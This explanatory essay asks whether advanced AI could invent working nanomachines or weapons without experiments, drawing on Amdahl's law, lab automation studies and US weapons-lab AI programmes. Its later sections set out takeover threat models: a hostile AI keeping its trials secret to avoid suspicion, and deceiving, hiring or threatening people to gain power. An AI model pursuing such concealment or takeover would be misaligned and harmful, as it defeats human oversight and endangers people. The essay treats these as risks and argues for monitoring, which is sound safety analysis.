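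Someone who can make many attempts at once can succeed even with poor predictions. If 300 designs each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Protein designers rely on this, but each of their attempts is an experiment whose result someone has to measure, and 300 proteins are much easier to make than 300 rockets.

These calculations can be wrong when errors have a common cause. If all twenty assumptions depend on the same approximation, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so critics who multiply a long chain of probabilities may exaggerate the risk of failure. If each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all twenty hold could be as high as 95%, if they only fail together, or as low as zero, if exactly one fails each time but which one varies. The calculations may also understate the risk, because the designer may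 have left an assumption off the list, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium.

When many designs are tried in parallel, a shared cause of failure makes it less likely that any of them will work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the simulation omits an effect that would ruin every design, and that otherwise each design has a 5% chance of working. Each design still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 300 designs works is only 20%. Chai Discovery's antibodies show a similar pattern. If every target had received 20 independent attempts with a 16% hit rate, only about 3% of the targets would have ended up without a binder, but half of them did.

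### One plan in five steps

In the 2023 post about band gaps, titotal went through the *AGI Ruin* scenario step by step. The test was whether an AI could carry out each step within the first few tries and with almost no experiments:

| Step | titotal's guess |
|---|---|
| Get people to help without raising suspicion | Easy, apart from a small risk that no calculation can remove |
| Design proteins that form a first tiny factory | Unlikely |
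| Use that factory to build a better one | Not without mistakes, but they would do little harm |
| Produce a weapon that works on every human body | Probably not |
| Coordinate its use across the whole planet | Probably not |

titotal was more than 99% confident that at least one step would be impossible to compute in practice. If we grant the first and third steps, the other three would need an average chance of about 22% each for their product to be 1%. That fits the words "unlikely" and "probably not", but only if the three steps are independent, which is doubtful. A system that could predict how newly designed proteins behave as machines would probably also be better at predicting their effects in the body. Without independence, 99% confidence requires at least one step to be close to impossible by itself.

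titotal describes these verdicts as guesses and claims no expertise in biology. They also apply to one fixed plan with a very high standard of success, since it has to work on practically everyone at once. titotal says explicitly that other plans might be computable, and doubts that a real AI would choose this one. A planner that could replace a failed step would have better odds than the product suggests.

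### Why circuit boards work

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that, if self-replicating nanomachines are possible, an inventor would still need good laboratories and a series of prototypes to make them. It accepts that some complex machines work the first time. An experienced engineer's new circuit board, for example, has a good chance of working because its chips behave very predictably when used as specified, but nobody has a comparable set of parts for nanomachines.

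Judging by the chip survey, most of the chips on a board didn't work the first time and were corrected before they went on sale, which is part of the reason the board does work the first time.

Some readers of the essay thought that a superintelligence could create its own set of parts. One pointed out that a designer needs detailed simulations only for the basic parts, and can then treat them as simple blocks, just as circuit designers ignore how charge moves inside a transistor. Another argued that working designs often tolerate details that nobody can simulate, and quoted Drexler's observation that the flow inside a water pipe may be turbulent and unpredictable, but the water still reaches the tap. A design could also include several mechanisms, any one of which would be enough.

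The essay's author replied that engineers had needed a lot of experimentation to find robust designs such as the reliable transistor. The author thinks even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail because the necessary data do not exist, which implies that all of them would share the same gap in knowledge. The author may be right, but the essay doesn't identify a specific missing measurement that would defeat every design. Still, choosing a safety margin for a new kind of part usually means comparing calculations with measurements of something similar.

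Yudkowsky answered that the same style of argument would have ruled out solving protein folding in 2008, when he argued only that a superintelligence could solve special cases chosen to be predictable. But programs had an archive of proteins to learn from, and no such archive exists for working artificial nanomachines. The reader who defended robust designs at greatest length was not very confident, and only if forced to choose a side would bet at even odds that a superintelligence could succeed without experiments.

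### Showing that something is possible

A calculation can show that a technology is possible long before anyone can build it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who in 1903 worked out that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation is

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass).

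Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket would have to weigh 8.5 times as much full as empty. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much full as empty. Tsiolkovsky could therefore choose the right kind of fuel without building anything.

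No rocket reached space for another 41 years. The equation doesn't cover how to keep an engine from blowing up or a rocket from tumbling. More than a century after it was published, new rockets still often fail on their first flights.

The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around most of the world. Epoch AI estimates that the idea was about 19 years ahead of its time. Clarke was right about the orbit but imagined the satellites as space stations with crews. Engineers instead built small automatic ones, and the first, Syncom 1, stopped transmitting in 1963 while its motor was carrying it towards its final orbit.

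Epoch AI calls this kind of work *exploratory engineering* and acknowledges that it chose examples that succeeded. A complete list would include designs that looked sound but did not succeed. Epoch AI argues, correctly, that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than forecasting when it will arrive. But an inventor who wants a design to work the first time needs much more than a plausible route.

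The essay's main criticism is that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, specifying the AI's abilities and equipment, and then estimating the time or resources required. It cites Damon Binder's work on energy as the only public example found. That work estimates that a solar power system built by abundant robot labour could double in size in weeks. A useful estimate for nanomachines would have to list the parts whose behaviour nobody has measured, with the number of tests each would need and how long those tests would take.

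## How far can more thinking replace experiments?

A machine that could do all the thinking for a research project in an afternoon would still have to wait for the experiments to finish. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, because the shopper still spends an hour choosing groceries. But they think experiments would slow a superintelligence less than the comparison suggests, since better thinking can also shorten the experimental work.

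### Amdahl's law

The rule behind the shopping example is *Amdahl's law*. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if much of it has to run in sequence. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same,

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the six years to about two days, but the project still takes just over four years. Thinking ten thousand times faster would save only another two days.

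To go faster, an inventor has to reduce the waiting. Suppose the four years consist of 16 experiments that take three months each, one after another. If better reasoning makes half of them unnecessary, the wait falls to two years. Running the remaining eight in two batches of four cuts it to six months, and replacing each experiment with a one-month test cuts it to two months.

Running four experiments at once requires four sets of equipment, and none of the four can depend on another's result. The one-month test can replace the three-month test only if it reveals the same things. If each of the eight experiments depends on the one before, the wait is eight months even with the faster test. The wait therefore depends more on how many experiments must happen in sequence than on the total number.

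### Old data, quicker tests and flexible designs

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to reduce the time spent waiting for experiments: finding the answer in old data, replacing a slow test with a faster one, running many rough tests in parallel, combining several tests into one, building equipment that runs tests faster, and making a device that works whichever theory is true.

A more careful reasoner could have caught the flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror from existing data, without any new measurement. The telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instrument that guided the polishing had a lens about 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two simpler instruments had revealed the error on the ground, but the manufacturer trusted the more precise one and dismissed their results.

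Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their example. They write that the theory was not tested on new data until eight years later, during the solar eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers already knew it was right because it explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. That prediction was only half the correct value. The First World War stopped a 1914 expedition from checking it, and by the end of 1915 Einstein had finished the theory and corrected the figure himself. His correction supports the claim that thinking can replace a test. But an engineer who had built something in 1911 using the best available theory would have been wrong by a factor of two.

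They add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The test itself could have been that quick, but nobody could launch a satellite in 1915, and the time needed to build the equipment is also part of the wait for a result.

Satellites are also their example of a design that works whichever theory is true. The test satellite NTS-2, launched in 1977, had a circuit that could apply Einstein's correction to its atomic clock on command, rather than the two clocks they attribute to GPS satellites, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Engineers left the circuit off for about 20 days and found the clock running fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, against a prediction of 446.5, then switched the correction on. This worked because the only uncertainty was one number that a circuit could adjust. Building in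 an alternative for every doubtful property of a new material would be much harder.

The Human Genome Project was due to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares give it as an example of people repeatedly finding and removing bottlenecks. That is fair, but the researchers did it by measuring faster, not by deducing any of the sequence from theory. Hundreds of automated machines read most of the sequence in little more than a year, around 1999 and 2000. About 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches, stayed unread until 2022, when researchers had machines that could read longer pieces of DNA.

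Combining many rough tests can give a reliable answer if their errors are independent. If a rough test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 15 such tests is right about 95% of the time. This method fails when all the tests share the same weakness. For example, testing a drug on a thousand dishes of skin cells will not reveal that it damages the liver.

None of these examples shows how much time a superintelligence would save in developing a new device, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how many tests such a device would need.

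### Choosing the test that removes the most uncertainty

An experiment is most informative when the possible explanations predict different results. *Optimal experimental design* turns this into a calculation. For every experiment a researcher could run, it works out how much the result should reduce uncertainty on average, then picks the best one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a version for automated laboratories, which scores each experiment as

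expected usefulness + *a* × expected information − *b* × cost − *c* × risk,

where *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how much the researcher cares about each. After the experiment, the laboratory updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule and calculates the scores again.

Suppose a part in a new engine has cracked, and four causes are equally likely: impure metal, a bad weld, heat, or vibration. Identifying the cause takes two bits of information.

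| Test | What it distinguishes | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Run an identical engine | Nothing, because all four causes predict another crack | 0 bits |
| Analyse the metal | Impurity from the other three | 0.81 bits |
| Run a part with purer metal and a better weld | Metal or weld from heat or vibration | 1 bit |
| Examine the crack under a microscope | All four | 2 bits |

The metal analysis has a one-in-four chance of identifying the cause. Otherwise it leaves three equally likely causes, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the test removes an average of 0.81 of the original 2 bits.

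The microscope is the best choice if all the tests take equally long. But if the microscope takes a month and each one-bit test takes three days, two one-bit tests that split the causes differently would find the cause in six days. The calculation assigns no value to running the identical engine because it covers only the four listed causes, but a full test can also reveal a fault that nobody listed.

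Good experimental design can save many tests. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated. Testing them one by one would take about 500 tests on average. But a chemist can number the bottles in binary, with ten digits each, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the number of the contaminated bottle, and all ten tests can run at once. Nobody, however intelligent, could guarantee finding the bottle with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations.

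### How well do AI systems choose experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI model being tested proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and compared the model with the best human attempt at each task.

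Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing time as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the 2.3 figure may soon be out of date. If a factor of 2.3 applied to the ten-year project, it would cut the four years of waiting to about 21 months.

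Physical experiments may not allow the same saving, because the tasks in the study had quick, reliable scoring, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two other models fell by about half, but four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect.

They also tested directly whether more thinking reduces the need for experiments. They required an older model, Opus 5.0, to keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle. It started writing numerical predictions in advance and setting conditions for stopping a run early. Its measured efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

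A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same series, and asked them to predict the scores. They compared the models' error with the error from simply repeating the last score, and with an estimated minimum error, which exists because identical runs vary randomly. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

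The study provides less evidence about invention. An AI classifier checked 540 of the models' final entries and about 1,600 experiments from their best attempts, and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' entries had none either.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to pick the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces this arrangement in drug discovery to a robot called Eve.

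*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang et al., 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured how many experiments the software saves. The median saving was sixfold, and it tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. Someone who picks recipes at random needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of finding one in the top 1% (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). A sixfold saving would reduce that to about 12.

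However, the studies usually compared the software with random choice, and a skilled chemist would do better than that. Most of them also looked up the results of old experiments in a table instead of running new ones, which makes the comparison easier but limits the software to experiments that someone has already done.

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had a harder standard to beat, the best published result. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed mixtures that use the contents of broken-open bacteria to make a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each one made.

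In six rounds over six months, GPT-5 designed 29,527 different mixtures. The best one cut the cost of making a standard test protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram, and made 27% more protein per litre. When the researchers tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made only six in amounts large enough to detect with a standard laboratory method.

GPT-5 designed the first round from general knowledge, without any results, and each later round reduced the cost further. But before the fourth round, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record, and also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Costs then fell sharply, and no one can tell how much of the fall came from GPT-5's reasoning.

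The project needed many experiments but saved time by running them in parallel. A reaction usually took 20 hours, so running all 29,527 one after another would have taken 67 years. If all the mixtures in a round could react at once, six rounds would take five days. Most of the six months must therefore have gone into preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing problems, all of which a better-organised laboratory could do faster. OpenAI explains that the best mixtures are hard to find without many experiments because the ingredients affect each other in ways that are not obvious. A superintelligence might need far fewer than 30,000 experiments, but the project doesn't show how many.

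### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He names five things that would limit or complement its intelligence:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
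- missing data
- systems that are inherently unpredictable
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

An AI willing to break human laws could escape some of the fourth limit, but not the others.

Amodei expects such a system to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could achieve this only if waiting for experiments took less than a tenth of the time research takes now. He expects AI to shorten the waiting too, by inventing better measuring tools and running many projects at once.

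Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. This is because he thinks some work needs an "irreducible" number of experiments done one after another. Running more projects in parallel increases total progress without shortening any one sequence of experiments.

Amodei cites the gene-editing method CRISPR as evidence that intelligence matters. He writes that scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. But in 1987 scientists had noticed only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 researchers suggested that these were part of an immune system, after finding that the DNA between the repeats matched known viruses. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and gene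 editing followed within about five years. The key clue did come from comparing sequences in databases, which a machine could have done faster, but earlier databases contained fewer viruses to compare.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly forecasts a century of progress in a decade for technology as a whole. It estimates that this would take roughly a thousand times as much research effort, then raises the figure to ten thousand to allow for experiments and equipment. The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and if experiments are a fixed bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law, no amount of additional thinking can compensate for them.

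The essay also points out that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics and software could advance quickly while drug development lags. This is a good argument about the whole economy, but it doesn't apply to a single device, which can't be finished until its slowest necessary experiment is.

### A billion years without a new experiment

In an online debate about molecular nanotechnology, one participant proposed a more extreme case in which 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, could think for a billion years. They would have 10³⁰ computer operations for simulations but could run essentially no new experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing nanotechnology that works.

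A critic running a company that was trying to develop such technology answered "absolutely not". The critic compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where a single look would help more than a billion years of thought, which would not help at all.

The comparison fits facts that no existing record would reveal, such as the trace of the wrong substance that probably triggered ritonavir's new crystal form. It fits less well when the answer follows from known laws, as the behaviour of a given set of atoms does. The engineers could in principle calculate that behaviour, but it is unclear whether 10³⁰ operations would be enough. The critic estimates that the world's largest supercomputer would need about 30,000 years to perform that many.

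The critic's stronger argument was that even if the engineers developed a fast approximate model of chemical reactions, they would struggle to tell whether to trust it for structures unlike any that chemists have made. They could compare it with published results, but some of those are wrong, and it is hard to tell which without a laboratory. The critic added that some simulated reactions for building nanotechnology had already failed to work as predicted in the laboratory. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes a similar problem in human expertise. In fields with little feedback, experienced people are often not much better than novices, because practice alone doesn't reveal their mistakes. But Sotala points out that the existence of limits on prediction doesn't mean that humans are close to them.

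The participant who proposed the thought experiment believed that the same team, given all the books of 1900 and plenty of video of the world, would have a good chance of reinventing nearly all modern technology without trials. The critic objected that this relies on hindsight, because we already know those inventions are possible and that people could build them from what existed in 1900, but nobody knows that about nanotechnology.

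The imaginary team also has far more time to think than any system Amodei describes. It would do 10 trillion person-years of thinking, as much as the world's roughly ten million researchers would do in a million years. A million copies of an AI, each working at 100 times human speed, would need 100,000 years to match that. A superintelligence might need much less thinking because its ideas were better, but the thought experiment can't be used to estimate how much less.

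Another participant suggested that an AI could email a laboratory to ask for a few especially useful measurements, but set the idea aside for the sake of the argument. The critic replied that no laboratory was doing the relevant research, and that none could easily start without years of preparation.

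## What changes if some experiments cannot be avoided?

An AI that needed a laboratory could try to get access to one, but titotal, who doubted that an AI could compute every step of the *AGI Ruin* scenario, argues that the need for experiments would still matter a great deal. If a hostile AI had to experiment, its plan would take longer and contain mistakes it could not foresee, and people could notice each trial.

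### Time, mistakes and discovery

titotal expects a fully computed plan to take days or weeks, which would leave people almost no time to react. But if the first proteins failed to form a working machine, the AI would need premises, staff and instruments to find out why. Someone would have to set up the equipment, maintain it and perhaps ship results between laboratories. A molecular factory might speed up such work, but that doesn't help an inventor who is still trying to build the first one.

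Extra time makes a sudden takeover less likely only if people use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within a day would have been "filled with far more risks". A year of laboratory work would give an AI's developers time to study it, correct it or shut it down. According to the essay on nanobots, an AI's operators could delay such machines by years if they wanted to, with a little cooperation from other countries.

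Experiments would correct many of the AI's mistakes, but some mistakes can't be undone. In one of titotal's examples, a few weapons go off early because of an unforeseen chemical reaction in the air, which warns everyone before the rest are ready. The AI would make other mistakes because it didn't know facts about people that it couldn't calculate. titotal imagines an AI trying to guess an employee's password after a week of conversation. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and a stranger named the cat twenty years ago, the conversation contains almost no information about it. A plan that involves a laboratory depends on many such facts, such as whether a staff member is unusually suspicious.

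Secrecy matters because an AI that openly declared war would be in a weak position, since it needs electricity and people can survive without it. If each trial has an independent 2% chance of making someone suspicious, the chance that at least one of *n* trials does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 10% for 5 trials, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200.

titotal therefore proposes watching for suspicious experiments, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and thinks this could be a crucial kind of safety work. Heavy simulation can also attract attention. If a model secretly spent half its computing power on proteins, its developers might replace it with a faster one or investigate why it was so slow.

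Governments already monitor for signs of nuclear weapons development. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy page on national security, AI tools are improving the early detection of nuclear proliferation, and the National Nuclear Security Administration tests leading AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. Nuclear programmes need rare materials and large, distinctive plants, but a laboratory making an unusual protein looks much like thousands of others, so it would be harder to monitor.

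### Would anyone be suspicious?

An AI that people trusted might not need secrecy, because it could openly propose useful research and people would gladly run the trials. Many companies already make molecules or run tests for outside customers, and in some laboratories robots do most of the work. GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 mixtures for Ginkgo's robots in a project whose purpose was to run experiments. The 2% calculation also fails here, because the chances are not independent. Once a reviewer has accepted a project as legitimate, all of its trials may pass without further questions.

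The nanobot essay accepts that an AI might eventually learn what it needed from research that looked harmless. But it argues that in the near term, the necessary data would be so specific to nanomachines that unrelated experiments wouldn't provide them. This argument is persuasive for a completely new kind of machine, but less so for a biological weapon, because ordinary medical research studies many of the same processes.

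An AI that feared discovery would also try to run fewer trials. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares software with space probes. Software engineers test constantly because a failed test does little harm, but the builders of a probe spend a long time getting it right and fit as many experiments into it as they can. If each trial risked exposing it, an AI would have a similar reason to think hard before each one, and running fewer trials would leave fewer signs.

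Monitoring could help even if it never detected anything, because an AI that skipped trials to avoid attention would have to accept a less reliable design or spend longer on calculation. How much this would hinder the AI depends on how few experiments it would need, which nobody knows.

### Weapons that already exist

The need for experiments weakens only scenarios in which an AI has to invent something. Nuclear weapons, computer intrusion, fraud and political persuasion all work, and the people who developed them already did the experiments. titotal's doubts about the five-step plan therefore don't apply to a plan that uses only existing methods.

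Some existing technologies could also become more dangerous just by being produced in larger numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if robots greatly expanded the world's industry, countries could build far larger nuclear arsenals. Copying a tested warhead takes factories and materials but few new experiments. Building the factories would also take time, and other countries might notice them, so titotal's points about time and discovery would partly apply to the factories instead of to experiments.

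In an online exchange, one participant argued that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without new nanotechnology, because it could earn or steal money, break into computers, and get people to do what it wanted by hiring, deceiving or threatening them. The other agreed that AI could take over eventually, but replied that an AI that destroyed civilisation too early would soon lose its electricity supply. The first then described an AI running on solar-powered chips, with a few robots to scavenge parts and build more robots. The second, who had assumed that the AI would rely on the power grid, conceded that such a system could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

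That concession may be too generous, because although the attack in this scenario could use proven methods, nobody has shown that a few robots can keep themselves running and rebuild an industry without human suppliers. An AI that wanted to survive its own attack would have to be confident that they could, and trials would be the obvious way to find out. An AI would not have this problem if it didn't care about surviving, or if it gained power gradually while people kept the factories running. The participants also discussed Joseph Stalin, who took control of the Soviet Union over several years without inventing any technology.

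### AI in weapons laboratories

In authorised weapons research, nobody has to justify running an experiment, and the main limit is how quickly engineers can build and test. The United States is now using AI to speed this up. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and equips them with AI. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes it as a $5 billion programme in which Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

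Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, writes that the programme will also improve warhead designs, look for new materials and speed up production (Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*). The programme will use the government's classified data. If that includes the results of past nuclear tests, an AI inside the laboratories could need fewer new experiments than the same AI anywhere else.

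The programme's first product from the nuclear laboratories is Aires Tide, a cone 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall that measures the heat and vibration a weapon would experience in flight. AI tools helped engineers shape its interior, place its components and improve its resistance to heat and stress. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) reports that the laboratories designed, built and tested several versions between October 2025 and March 2026, which would normally take about two years. NNSA (2026) says development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing, though Sandia's figures put the speedup closer to five times.

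AI did not remove the need for prototypes. The team built one from carbon fibre and several smaller ones before the final metal version. In May the team dropped a half-scale model from a balloon at 32,000 feet. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres per second. A long-range missile's warhead enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres per second and has about 250 times as much energy per kilogram. The drop tests therefore can't show whether the vehicle would survive a real flight.

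Aires Tide is itself a tool for experiments, and Sandia hopes that vehicles like it will allow more frequent flight tests. A new weapon that needed ten rounds of design and testing, one after another, would take 20 years at two years a round, but just over four years at five months a round. Printing Aires Tide's metal body took less than six days of the five months, so a faster printer would save little more time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will get around such limits first by directing many more people to run experiments in parallel, and later by using robots.

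The rest of the US military also wants to move faster. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) expects AI to change how the country develops capabilities as well as how it fights. AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the approach as rapid experimentation, fewer barriers, and continuous testing and evaluation. Much of this concerns software for managing battles and offices, which takes far less time to test than a missile.

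Williams argues that being able to produce new nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from developing their own, and says that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China but not an arms race. Rivals might instead decide to speed up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country about to lose its military position might even attack first. Neither argument shows which reaction is more likely.

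### Who oversees the experiments?

US officials say that people will stay in charge. Williams writes that AI may support human experts but never replace them, and that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. The commercial AI model behind Aires Tide ran on classified computers with no outside connection. This isolation helps keep designs from leaking, but it doesn't help reviewers notice flaws in designs they don't fully understand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that countries are adding AI to nuclear systems before they have adequate safeguards, and calls on all nuclear-armed states to review the dangers.

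Rules for automated laboratories are at an earlier stage. The Genesis order, published on the government's govinfo site, gave the energy secretary 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review which federal laboratories could carry out experiments and manufacturing under AI direction, and what technical and operational standards they would need. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the order can't create new funding or legal authority, but sees it as an opportunity to modernise the oversight of *dual-use* research, meaning research that could help both peaceful and harmful projects.

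Automation could make titotal's proposal easier to carry out, because the software that controls the robots can record every instruction and result. But no human reviewer could carefully check 30,000 mixtures, so other AI systems would probably have to do most of the checking, and someone would have to make sure those systems were reliable. The nanobot essay suggested the more cautious policy of keeping AI out of biotechnology laboratories for now, since it could gather useful data there and influence the experiments. The Genesis Mission is doing nearly the opposite in federal research.

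### Signs that fewer experiments are needed

A government or laboratory could look for several signs that calculation was replacing experiments, though each could mislead:

| Observation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Forecasts recorded before a test match its result, even for designs unlike earlier ones | The laboratory publishes only its best forecasts |
| More designs work when first built | Designers have become less ambitious or count more results as successes |
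| Projects need fewer rounds of testing in sequence | Each round contains more tests |
| Predictions stay accurate without recent measurements of similar devices | The measurements had leaked into the training data |
| Inspectors repeat tests that a laboratory has dropped, and find no faults | They checked too few devices |
| Unexpected causes of failure become rarer | Engineers are testing less, so they find fewer failures |

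The evidence so far differs by field. Far more designed proteins bind their targets than in 2022, but the share of chips that work the first time they are made has apparently fallen.

The nanobot essay lists other developments that would change its author's mind, including humanoid robots and factories that can make new machines without much retooling. These would let an AI run experiments with less human help, though it would still need just as many. Better measurements of molecular parts, or quantum computers that could simulate them accurately, would reduce the number of experiments needed.

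Showing that a test is unnecessary takes a long record of success. If a laboratory builds *n* independent designs and all of them work, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty successes put that limit at about 10%, and 300 put it at about 1%. A laboratory that stops testing after thirty will not find out whether the true rate is 1% or 9% until its devices are in use.
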